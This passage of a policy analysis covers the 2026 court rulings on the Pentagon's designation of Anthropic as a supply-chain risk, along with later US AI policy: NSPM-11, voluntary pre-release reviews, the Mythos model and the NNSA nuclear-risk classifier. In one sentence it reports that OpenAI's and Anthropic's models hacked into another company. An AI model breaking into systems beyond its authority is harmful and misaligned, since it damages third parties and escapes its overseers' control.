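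The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, specifically 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Its list of harmful acts is similar, but with "any person" in place of "an adversary" and "manipulate" in place of "subvert". Before excluding a supplier under either law, an official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

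| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What officials can do | Exclude the supplier from national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
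| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires notice to Congress instead | Notice and a chance to reply first, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and it filed both suits on 9 March. Section 3252 does not let the Secretary exclude a company from other agencies or order military contractors to stop all business with it. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, argued that Hegseth's public statements went far beyond what the statute supports.

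### The California ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The ruling covered President Trump's order to every federal agency, Hegseth's order to military contractors, and the formal designation under section 3252. She had kept all three suspended since 26 March.

On its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech.

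Government lawyers said the case involved only a refusal to accept a contract term, not speech. Lin replied that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern, and that Anthropic was discussing the limits on government use of frontier AI, not just one contract. She relied largely on the officials' own writing as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Emil Michael's memo of 2 March also cited Anthropic's hostility in the press.

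The government also argued that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. It said that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and got into trouble only when it rejected the term. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance, and nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. She also cited a court filing in which the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She read this as a concession that the government would have considered Anthropic a risk even if it had signed.

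That inference is weaker than the rest of her reasoning. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that it would be designated if it did not sign, which implies that signing would have prevented the designation. What government lawyers wrote months later is poor evidence of what Hegseth would have done if Amodei had agreed.

Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic a warning and a chance to reply before acting. The Fifth Amendment normally requires both when the government publicly labels a company a danger and takes away its right to compete for federal work, as it had done to Anthropic. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Anthropic knew that officials disliked its terms, but it did not see the factual case against it until after it had sued. Anthropic says it received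 the determination, dated 3 March, on 19 March.

An earlier hearing might have made a difference, because Anthropic could have responded to the main fear in Michael's memo, that the company could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic later explained in court that it has no such access, and no one challenged this.

Lin found little in the written record to support the designation. The only analysis behind it was the four-page memo, which Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Michael did not explain in the memo how Anthropic could technically interfere. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but this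 one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees and did not discuss a milder measure in them, although the statute requires that discussion.

Lin concluded that the officials' stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition, because the definition covers "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms".

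The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his authority by telling every agency to stop using Claude. Lin still blocked Trump's order as retaliation, so her ruling leaves open whether a president could give a similar order for a lawful reason. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

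### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The central question was whether a company can "manipulate" its own product without meaning any harm. Anthropic argued that Congress had aimed the law at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority read the words more broadly, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, a developer that trains its model to refuse certain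 tasks is manipulating the product to deny some of its functions.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic's strongest factual point was that it cannot access a model after delivery. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Suppose the Pentagon approves one model in January and wants its successor in July. Anthropic cannot change the January model, but it decides what the July model will refuse to do. The Pentagon could keep using the January model, but it would fall behind.

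Lin had dismissed the same worry because the Pentagon tests every new model and decides when to start using it. Both courts have a point. Testing lets the Pentagon reject a bad successor, but if the July model refused tasks that soldiers had come to depend on, the Pentagon would still have to look for a replacement at a time it had not chosen.

The two courts also described past events differently. Lin described an Anthropic executive who had questioned one military use of Claude and then done nothing about it. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation, and said the dispute had left the Pentagon uncertain whether the model would perform as needed. The majority added that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". One known case involved the Centers for Disease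 Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin found no sign that it blamed Anthropic for anything worse than a technical problem.

On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term it "deemed essential", not for that advocacy.

The majority was equally brief about milder measures. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's conclusion that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. This reasoning makes the requirement concerning milder measures easy to meet, since a complete ban is nearly always simpler to run than a partial one.

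The Pentagon had claimed urgency to skip the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires. It sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. The majority held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and could not show that an earlier one would have helped. But an official who has publicly called a decision final is less likely to be moved by objections than one who is still deciding. If a rejected appeal always makes up for the lack of a hearing, an agency risks little by acting before it hears objections.

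The courts disagree largely about how far judges should trust the Secretary. The government told the D.C. Circuit that deference to his judgment was "at its apex" in a case like this, according to Law & Crime. Lin accepted that courts owe officials deference on national security but said she could find no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson drew the opposite conclusion from the same list of words. Because "manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she took it to mean something similar, namely "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She thought Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

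She also thought that any supplier replacing Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Congress wrote "an adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one, which supports the majority's view that a loyal American company can pose a risk. But that change concerns who might do the harm. "Any person" includes a bribed engineer at a trusted firm, for example, whose act would still be sabotage. So the phrase doesn't settle whether openly enforcing a contract term counts as manipulation.

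The majority's definition would cover much more than Anthropic, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Anthropic's model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply equally to ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI says it has full discretion over the filters on its Pentagon service, so on the majority's reading it too can manipulate a product to deny some of its functions. OpenAI would then be protected mainly by the Secretary's judgment that excluding it is unnecessary.

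A later court could read the ruling more narrowly, though few companies would want to be the test case. The majority relied on actual refusals and on a dispute about a particular operation, and a supplier with no such history might not present the same risk.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts applied different statutes, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over section 4713. Its judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. Claude can therefore be a supply-chain risk under section 4713 even if it is not one under section 3252.

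The two courts' findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that officials were punishing speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that they were responding to the refusal of a contract term. Formally, the courts were reviewing different decisions, but Hegseth made both at the same time and for much the same reasons. We cannot tell from the timing which court is right, because Amodei rejected the term and publicly criticised it in the same statement on 26 February.

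Each account seems to explain part of what happened. The refused term is a good explanation for why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, because Hegseth had made signing the condition. It does not explain why the Treasury had to drop Claude, or why a company that makes boots for the Army could no longer use it for payroll. Those measures make more sense as an attempt to make an example of Anthropic.

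| Measure | What the supplier loses | Legal position after both rulings |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops buying Claude | Its own contracts | Lawful, and nobody disputes it |
| The Pentagon bars Claude from contractors' work for it | Sales through partners | Upheld under section 4713, though unlawful under section 3252 |
| Every federal agency stops using Claude | Civilian agencies | Blocked as retaliation |
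| Military contractors end all business with Anthropic | Private customers | Blocked, and the government concedes that no statute allows it |

Neither ruling is final. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the full court is willing to step in, but not how often it does, because the list leaves out the rulings for the executive that it let stand.

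The government had also appealed Lin's temporary March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Bot Mutiny cited a WIRED report that the litigation could last for years. In the meantime, a developer negotiating with the Pentagon has to plan for the possibility that the exclusion will stand.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

While the courts were considering the designations, the President set a general policy on AI suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, replaced the October 2024 memorandum whose "guardrails" OpenAI had praised. The new memorandum instructs the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, but it is not a statute and gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

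The memorandum requires these agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that agency staff depend on. They must also ensure that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

If the rule is about technical control, Anthropic's old arrangement with the Pentagon satisfied most of it, because the company could not alter a delivered model or switch it off. Its two prohibitions were only contract terms, so they would break the rule only if the "capability" to prevent use includes a legal right to object. OpenAI's arrangement seems to fit the rule less well, since OpenAI runs the model in its own cloud and says it can update the filters as it sees fit. But the rule's wording is ambiguous. If the words about knowledge and approval apply to blocking as well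 as to modification, the rule would allow filters that the Pentagon has accepted.

The memorandum does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". Its accountability section bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", so it does not help a developer that objects to lawful surveillance.

Agency heads must terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. This includes contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads may terminate for convenience, which ends a contract without blaming the supplier, or for default, which treats the supplier as having failed to perform and can count against it in later bids.

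The memorandum does not define a "pattern of conduct". One refusal in one negotiation seems unlikely to qualify, but refusing the same term in five contracts might. The policy is also broad. One of its aims is to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay", so an official could argue that a developer that repeatedly held back new models for safety testing was acting against the policy. The penalty is mostly a refusal to buy, so it would be harder to challenge than the orders Lin blocked. A company would probably have to show that an agency was punishing its speech.

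Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year when a relationship is necessary for national security, for example to test a model, share intelligence about threats or support a critical mission. They must report each exception to two of the President's advisers within 30 days.

Such exceptions could suit a developer with a model that nobody else can match. In April, while the Pentagon was still calling Anthropic a risk, company leaders discussed the new Mythos model with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. But a supplier whose access runs out within a year has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the officials who could renew it, so an exception may preserve a developer's access while making the developer less independent.

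The public text names no company, although it criticises earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It called for a classified annex by early September, which may be more specific. It also requires the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons.

### The price of dissent

Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 if all the measures took effect. They were in effect for only 27 days before Lin suspended them. The surviving exclusion is much narrower, covering Pentagon work but not work for civilian agencies or private customers.

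The measures did some damage even in 27 days, because agencies obeyed before any court could act. State Department staff received internal messages to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", with the reason given as "[p]er POTUS". The agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude the day after Trump's post. A supplier deciding whether to refuse has to allow for unlawful measures too, since it may lose customers while it waits for a court to rule.

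Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen in 2026. Lin gave this little weight because the reports they cited came after her order had restored the company's position. This is a fair reason to doubt that the growth shows the measures were harmless. The growth is still encouraging for another developer judging the risk if it has plenty of commercial customers and can afford months of litigation, but a start-up that sells mostly to defence contractors has neither advantage.

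In the bargaining model's invented example, court rulings can change whether a supplier gives in. A supplier that valued a restriction at 40 gave in when refusing meant losing a contract worth 20 and suffering a punishment worth 50. If judges confine the punishment to Pentagon work and the loss from it falls to 15, the supplier would lose only 35 in total, so it refuses. A company with few customers outside defence might still face a punishment close to 50, in which case it would give in despite the rulings.

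A lawful exclusion can also lead contractors to drop a supplier from work that the exclusion doesn't cover. After the D.C. Circuit ruled, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may use Claude to write code for both a missile programme and an airline, and separating the two could be harder than switching models. If enough contractors switch, Anthropic will lose some of the private business that Lin's ruling protects.

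The evidence on chilled speech is less direct than the evidence on money. Thirty-eight employees of leading AI companies told Lin that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" about how the technology could go wrong. The government did not dispute that its actions would deter an ordinary speaker, but that legal test does not measure how many people have actually stopped speaking. Many people did speak out in this case, and those who filed briefs for Anthropic in Washington included 149 former judges, retired military officers and Catholic theologians.

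No competing developer filed one there in its own name, although some of their employees did. Fear of the Pentagon could explain this, but so could self-interest, since the competitors stood to win the work that Anthropic lost. The court record would not include anyone who decided to keep quiet about military AI in 2026, so the amount of chilled speech is unknown.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in Washington, thought that the California ruling had the wrong priorities. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier of something vital "reserves control over lawful military uses".

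This is a strong argument for replacing a supplier that has reservations, and a reasonable one for keeping its model out of subcontracts. It is not a reason for civilian agencies or private firms to drop the model as well. It also assumes that a supplier that signs has no reservations. Suppose two developers both doubt that their models can safely choose targets. One says so, and the Pentagon excludes it. The other signs, then trains its next model to be a little more reluctant to choose targets. The Pentagon now depends on a supplier whose doubts it has not heard. This becomes more likely the more harshly it punishes developers that state their doubts openly.

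Both courts treated public advocacy on AI safety as protected speech, so a developer that signs the Pentagon's terms can keep arguing for stricter rules with some legal protection. If it also refuses to supply the Pentagon on those terms, the D.C. Circuit's ruling allows the Pentagon to exclude it from the entire defence supply chain. Officials know this, so they have less reason to make concessions to a supplier that cannot risk leaving.

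## What hearing on safety the ties have won

Between 2024 and 2026, officials changed some AI policies after dealing with developers. Some changes concern military use, meaning what armed forces and spy agencies may do with a model. Others concern catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone build a nuclear weapon or break into the computers that run hospitals and power grids. A supplier could influence one kind of policy but not the other, because the official who negotiates a surveillance clause may have no say in how the government tests dangerous models.

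### OpenAI's surveillance clause

On 2 March 2026, OpenAI published wording against domestic surveillance, the clearest change a supplier has obtained on military use. OpenAI could ask for the clause directly because it was a supplier, and the Pentagon agreed within three days of the original deal.

But public criticism seems to have prompted the request. AFP's *OpenAI says to 'amend' Pentagon deal to ensure surveillance safeguards* (2026) reported that the change followed complaints that OpenAI was giving military officials too much power without oversight. The timing had not helped, since Altman announced the deal just hours after publicly backing Anthropic for standing firm, according to Fortune. He later wrote that OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", Axios reported. OpenAI could have held out for the stronger wording before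 it signed on 27 February. Either it did not ask or the Pentagon refused, and the main change over the weekend was the public reaction.

The Pentagon also needed a good substitute for Claude, so OpenAI probably had more leverage that weekend than it has had since. The two sides had not formally signed the revised agreement as of 3 March, according to sources cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

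OpenAI hoped the changes would "help create a pathway for other labs" to work with the department. There is little sign that the Pentagon offered every lab the same protection. Google's reported terms, for example, limit surveillance less strictly. OpenAI appears to have changed its own contract but not the Pentagon's general policy.

The Pentagon's planned working group with developers could be more valuable than a contract clause, because developers could use it to comment on rules that apply to every supplier. OpenAI gave no start date, chair or agenda for the group, and it is unclear whether it has met.

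### The directive on autonomous weapons

If the group did meet that summer, an obvious subject was Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which Trump's memorandum of 5 June had ordered the Pentagon to update. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum added that agencies would have to review important guidance every year to keep up with AI.

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), came from the department's policy office and replaced a 2012 version. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it to reporters, called the changes fairly minor. He told Breaking Defense and other outlets that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that the release "was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy". He also pointed out that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

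That explanation cannot account for another rewrite after only three years. Anthropic's refusal to allow its model in fully autonomous weapons had just made the subject a national controversy, so the dispute may have contributed to the President's order. Growing drone purchases by armed forces and the great improvement in AI models since January 2023 could also have prompted it. Even if the dispute did lead to the rewrite, it may have provoked officials to seek looser rules, when Anthropic thought the existing ones too weak.

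The update was due by early September. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reported that it was still pending in late July and blamed part of the difficulty on disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued the new version, but it has gone ahead with reorganising its forces. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

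No public evidence shows that a supplier shaped the new directive. A published draft would let readers compare it with what developers had asked for. For example, Amodei told the Pentagon in January that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. If the directive required a separate reliability test for language models, Anthropic could reasonably claim some credit, although the Pentagon's own test engineers might have proposed the same thing.

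### Nuclear-weapons safeguards

The best example of a useful tie on catastrophic risk is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. A developer cannot easily find out whether its model gives away weapons secrets, because most of its staff are not allowed to know them. Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, said in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that the government had "unique expertise" for testing such risks.

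The NNSA first tested what Claude would reveal, then helped Anthropic build a classifier that separates harmless conversations from worrying ones. The classifier has to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy asking how to make a bomb. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* described how the agency supplied a list of nuclear risk indicators. Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial prompts to test the classifier without using real users' conversations, and the agency checked whether they were classified correctly.

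The classifier was right 96 per cent of the time in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), which would mean about 12 mistakes on 300 prompts. Artificial prompts may be easier to judge than questions from a spy hiding their purpose, but Anthropic wrote that early results from real conversations were good. By August 2025 it was using the classifier on Claude's traffic. It also promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA.

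This probably made Claude safer, but the influence ran mainly from the government to the developer. The agency told Anthropic what to look for, and Anthropic changed its product. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic changed the government's nuclear policy or its rules for AI companies.

The NNSA partnership does not seem to have depended on a military sale either. It was more than a year old by August 2025, so it began before Anthropic announced its deal with Palantir in November 2024. But safety testing and government sales do overlap. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and the NNSA partnership was partly about how to deploy Claude safely in top-secret environments. A developer that refused all classified work might have found the tests for nuclear risks harder to arrange.

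The break with the Pentagon then put this cooperation at risk. The NNSA was among the agencies that issued stop-work orders after Trump's ban of 27 February 2026. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) drew attention to the classifier a week after the ban. The public record does not show whether the stop-work orders covered the classifier, or whether all the work resumed after Judge Lin suspended the ban on 26 March. Anthropic could presumably keep running the classifier on its own systems, but it would need the agency's help to revise the list of indicators or to check a new model against classified knowledge.

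A developer that worked with the NNSA but did not sell to the Pentagon would have had no contract terms for the Pentagon to dispute. In this case, a quarrel about surveillance and autonomous weapons stopped work at the agency best placed to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear bomb. Defenders of contracting could fairly reply that an extraordinary order, which a court later blocked, caused the interruption. But a developer that wants such cooperation to continue still has to consider that there could be another order like it.

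### Testing before release

Governments also test models for dangerous abilities through civilian institutes. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share their models with it in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to have theirs reviewed before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

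The dates make it unlikely that military contracts produced these agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, before either had announced a defence deal. The report on techyes attributes those two agreements to President Joe Biden's push for AI safeguards. Google and xAI had held Pentagon agreements for about ten months before they agreed to CAISI's reviews, so a developer could have either arrangement without the other.

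The timing in May 2026 is harder to interpret. The Pentagon's 1 May announcement of classified agreements included Google, Microsoft and xAI's owner, SpaceX. Someone in the government may have linked these agreements to testing, but there is no public evidence of it. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic's Mythos model, which had alarmed officials in April, made both the government and the companies more interested in testing.

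AI developers could offer the British government early access to new models, which it wanted, without selling to the armed forces. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. Britain did not sign memoranda of understanding with Anthropic or OpenAI until 2025.

Testing agreements give developers regular contact with officials whose job is safety. This is closer to what contracting is supposed to provide than most contact with military users. But an agreement to test does not oblige the government to act on the results, or the developer to delay a release because of them. Trump's February order interrupted the NNSA's work with Anthropic, but it is unclear whether it also interrupted CAISI's.

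### Mythos and the White House

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. That ability helps defenders repair their systems and attackers break into them, so Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations. The company was then still blacklisted and suing the Pentagon.

Officials approached Anthropic despite the blacklist. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by 16 April the White House was discussing how federal agencies could use the model. Even officials who disliked the company admitted that its tools could help national security, or damage it in the wrong hands. Boak and O'Brien's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted to sound out Dario Amodei about Mythos. She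 and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met him on 17 April. An official told Axios that everyone was complaining and that the matter had been "elevated to Susie to hear Dario out".

The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and said it had covered the balance between innovation and safety, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). The White House planned similar talks with other AI companies. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he replied, "I have no idea". Two days later, Axios reported that the Pentagon's own National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos Preview.

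This is about as close to an experiment as these cases come, because Anthropic's leaders and their opinions on safety were the same in April as in February. By April, the company had lost its Pentagon contract and gained a much more capable model, and its access to senior officials had improved. It seems very likely that Anthropic got the meeting because of the model's capability.

Judge Lin had also suspended Trump's ban three weeks earlier, which made it legally easier for civilian agencies to discuss using Claude. Anthropic's earlier classified work may have helped too, because the company already knew how to deliver a model to secret networks. A developer that had avoided all government work might have got the same meeting but would probably have taken longer to get its model to the NSA.

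The attention also led the government to restrict Anthropic. According to the law firm Jones Walker, on 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos for cyber defence. On 12 June the government put export controls on the Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the Commerce Secretary lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company added safeguards.

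A very capable model can therefore get its developer a hearing with officials, but it also gives them a reason to control the developer. It is not known whether Amodei changed anyone's mind in April. If he did, the effect would most likely appear in the order on AI and cybersecurity that the White House drafted in the following weeks.

### The order on voluntary reviews

Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements for powerful AI models on his first day back in office. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), closely resembles them but is voluntary.

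The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) mostly concerns the government's own computer defences. Its part about developers requires several agencies to create a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may give the government early access to it. The developer and the government can also choose trusted partners together, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. Officials may not turn any of this into a compulsory licence.

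Early access can last up to 30 days. Just Security pointed out that this period comes before a model's release to the other trusted partners, who might then have the model to themselves for much longer. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) and other news reports described it instead as the 30 days before a public release.

Mythos is the most convincing explanation for the change of policy. The administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI for more than a year, while four leading developers held Pentagon agreements. It started drafting rules within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) noted that Bessent had reportedly played an "outsized" part in AI policy since Mythos. The administration also faced political pressure. Days before the planned signing, Trump's former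 adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures from the President's movement urged him to make testing mandatory.

Anthropic was also invited to the signing ceremony, originally planned for 21 May, while the Pentagon was still excluding its products. In August it joined Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI at a meeting in Washington to go over the draft review framework (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) also names Google as a participant. Neither Anthropic nor Meta was among the eight companies with the Pentagon's new classified agreements, so a company evidently did not need one to be consulted.

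The best evidence that industry influenced the order is how it changed. The White House called off the May ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the President that morning. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, he reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary reviews could become a licensing system in practice and slow American companies down. Sacks had long distrusted this kind of policy. According to Jones Walker, he had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using "fearmongering" to get regulations that suited it.

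The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order allows 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The other notable change was a requirement to consult the Commerce Secretary. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico's description of the shorter period as "the AI industry's latest victory".

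So industry probably did influence a policy on catastrophic risk, but toward less review, and at least partly through a former official with access to the President, not through anyone's contract. The evidence isn't conclusive, because one of Frazier and Rozenshtein's sources thought Trump simply "hates regulation". Nor has anyone established which companies asked for the change, so it is unclear whether defence suppliers pushed harder for it than others.

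A shorter review is also not necessarily worse for safety. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had enough staff to examine every model that might arrive during a 90-day window, and cited three months in which developers released six models. If testers can find the serious flaws within 30 days, the remaining 60 would mostly delay access for people who want to use the model to repair software. But an agency short of staff might need the extra time because it cannot test several models at once.

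The order's coverage is also limited. The classified test measures cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens might not qualify for review.

### The September accord and the task force

Public worry about AI was much more visible by autumn. OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later found that its own models had done the same three times. On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies to address Americans' fears about the technology. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he signed a voluntary accord with Amodei and leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and xAI.

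The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court, though the text leaves open the possibility of making the promises law. Amodei, who had called for slower AI development, told reporters that the response to the risks was "still under discussion".

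Five days later Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, which he named the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the members announced so far:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads it;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law;
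- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service.

It reports to Trump and Wiles. Trump said it would consult AI companies, along with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

This could make military contracts more useful to developers that want to influence general AI policy. Until October, a supplier that worked closely with Michael's office was dealing mainly with a customer. Now Michael helps to coordinate policy for the whole government, and the intelligence agencies that Clayton oversees also buy AI. A developer that has proved helpful on their classified projects may find it easier to get a hearing.

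But the same appointments could hurt a developer that has argued with its customer, as Anthropic has. Michael led the Pentagon's side of that dispute, and Kupor's agency was one of the first to drop Claude. None of the four people named came from the Commerce Department, whose staff test models for dangerous abilities. It is too early to tell what difference the appointments have made to policy.

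### What secrecy hides

Secrecy makes most of these cases hard to judge. Anthropic understandably did not disclose what the NNSA found in its first tests of Claude, because the results might help someone build a bomb. The test for which models count as covered frontier models is classified. The White House also planned to keep its review framework from the public while letting companies that might take part read it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology.

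Some successes may be secret. A cleared engineer may have persuaded an official to include another dangerous capability in the classified test, and both would be forbidden to talk about it. A company could equally have asked in secret for a higher threshold so that its next model would escape review. Defenders of contracting sometimes have good reason to say that their best evidence is confidential, but outsiders can't give much weight to evidence they can't check.

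Some kinds of influence would be hard to hide. If suppliers had persuaded the government to require testing by all developers, Congress or an agency would have had to publish the rule so that companies could follow it. No such federal rule has appeared, so any hidden successes are more likely to be in technical tests, classified guidance or individual contracts.

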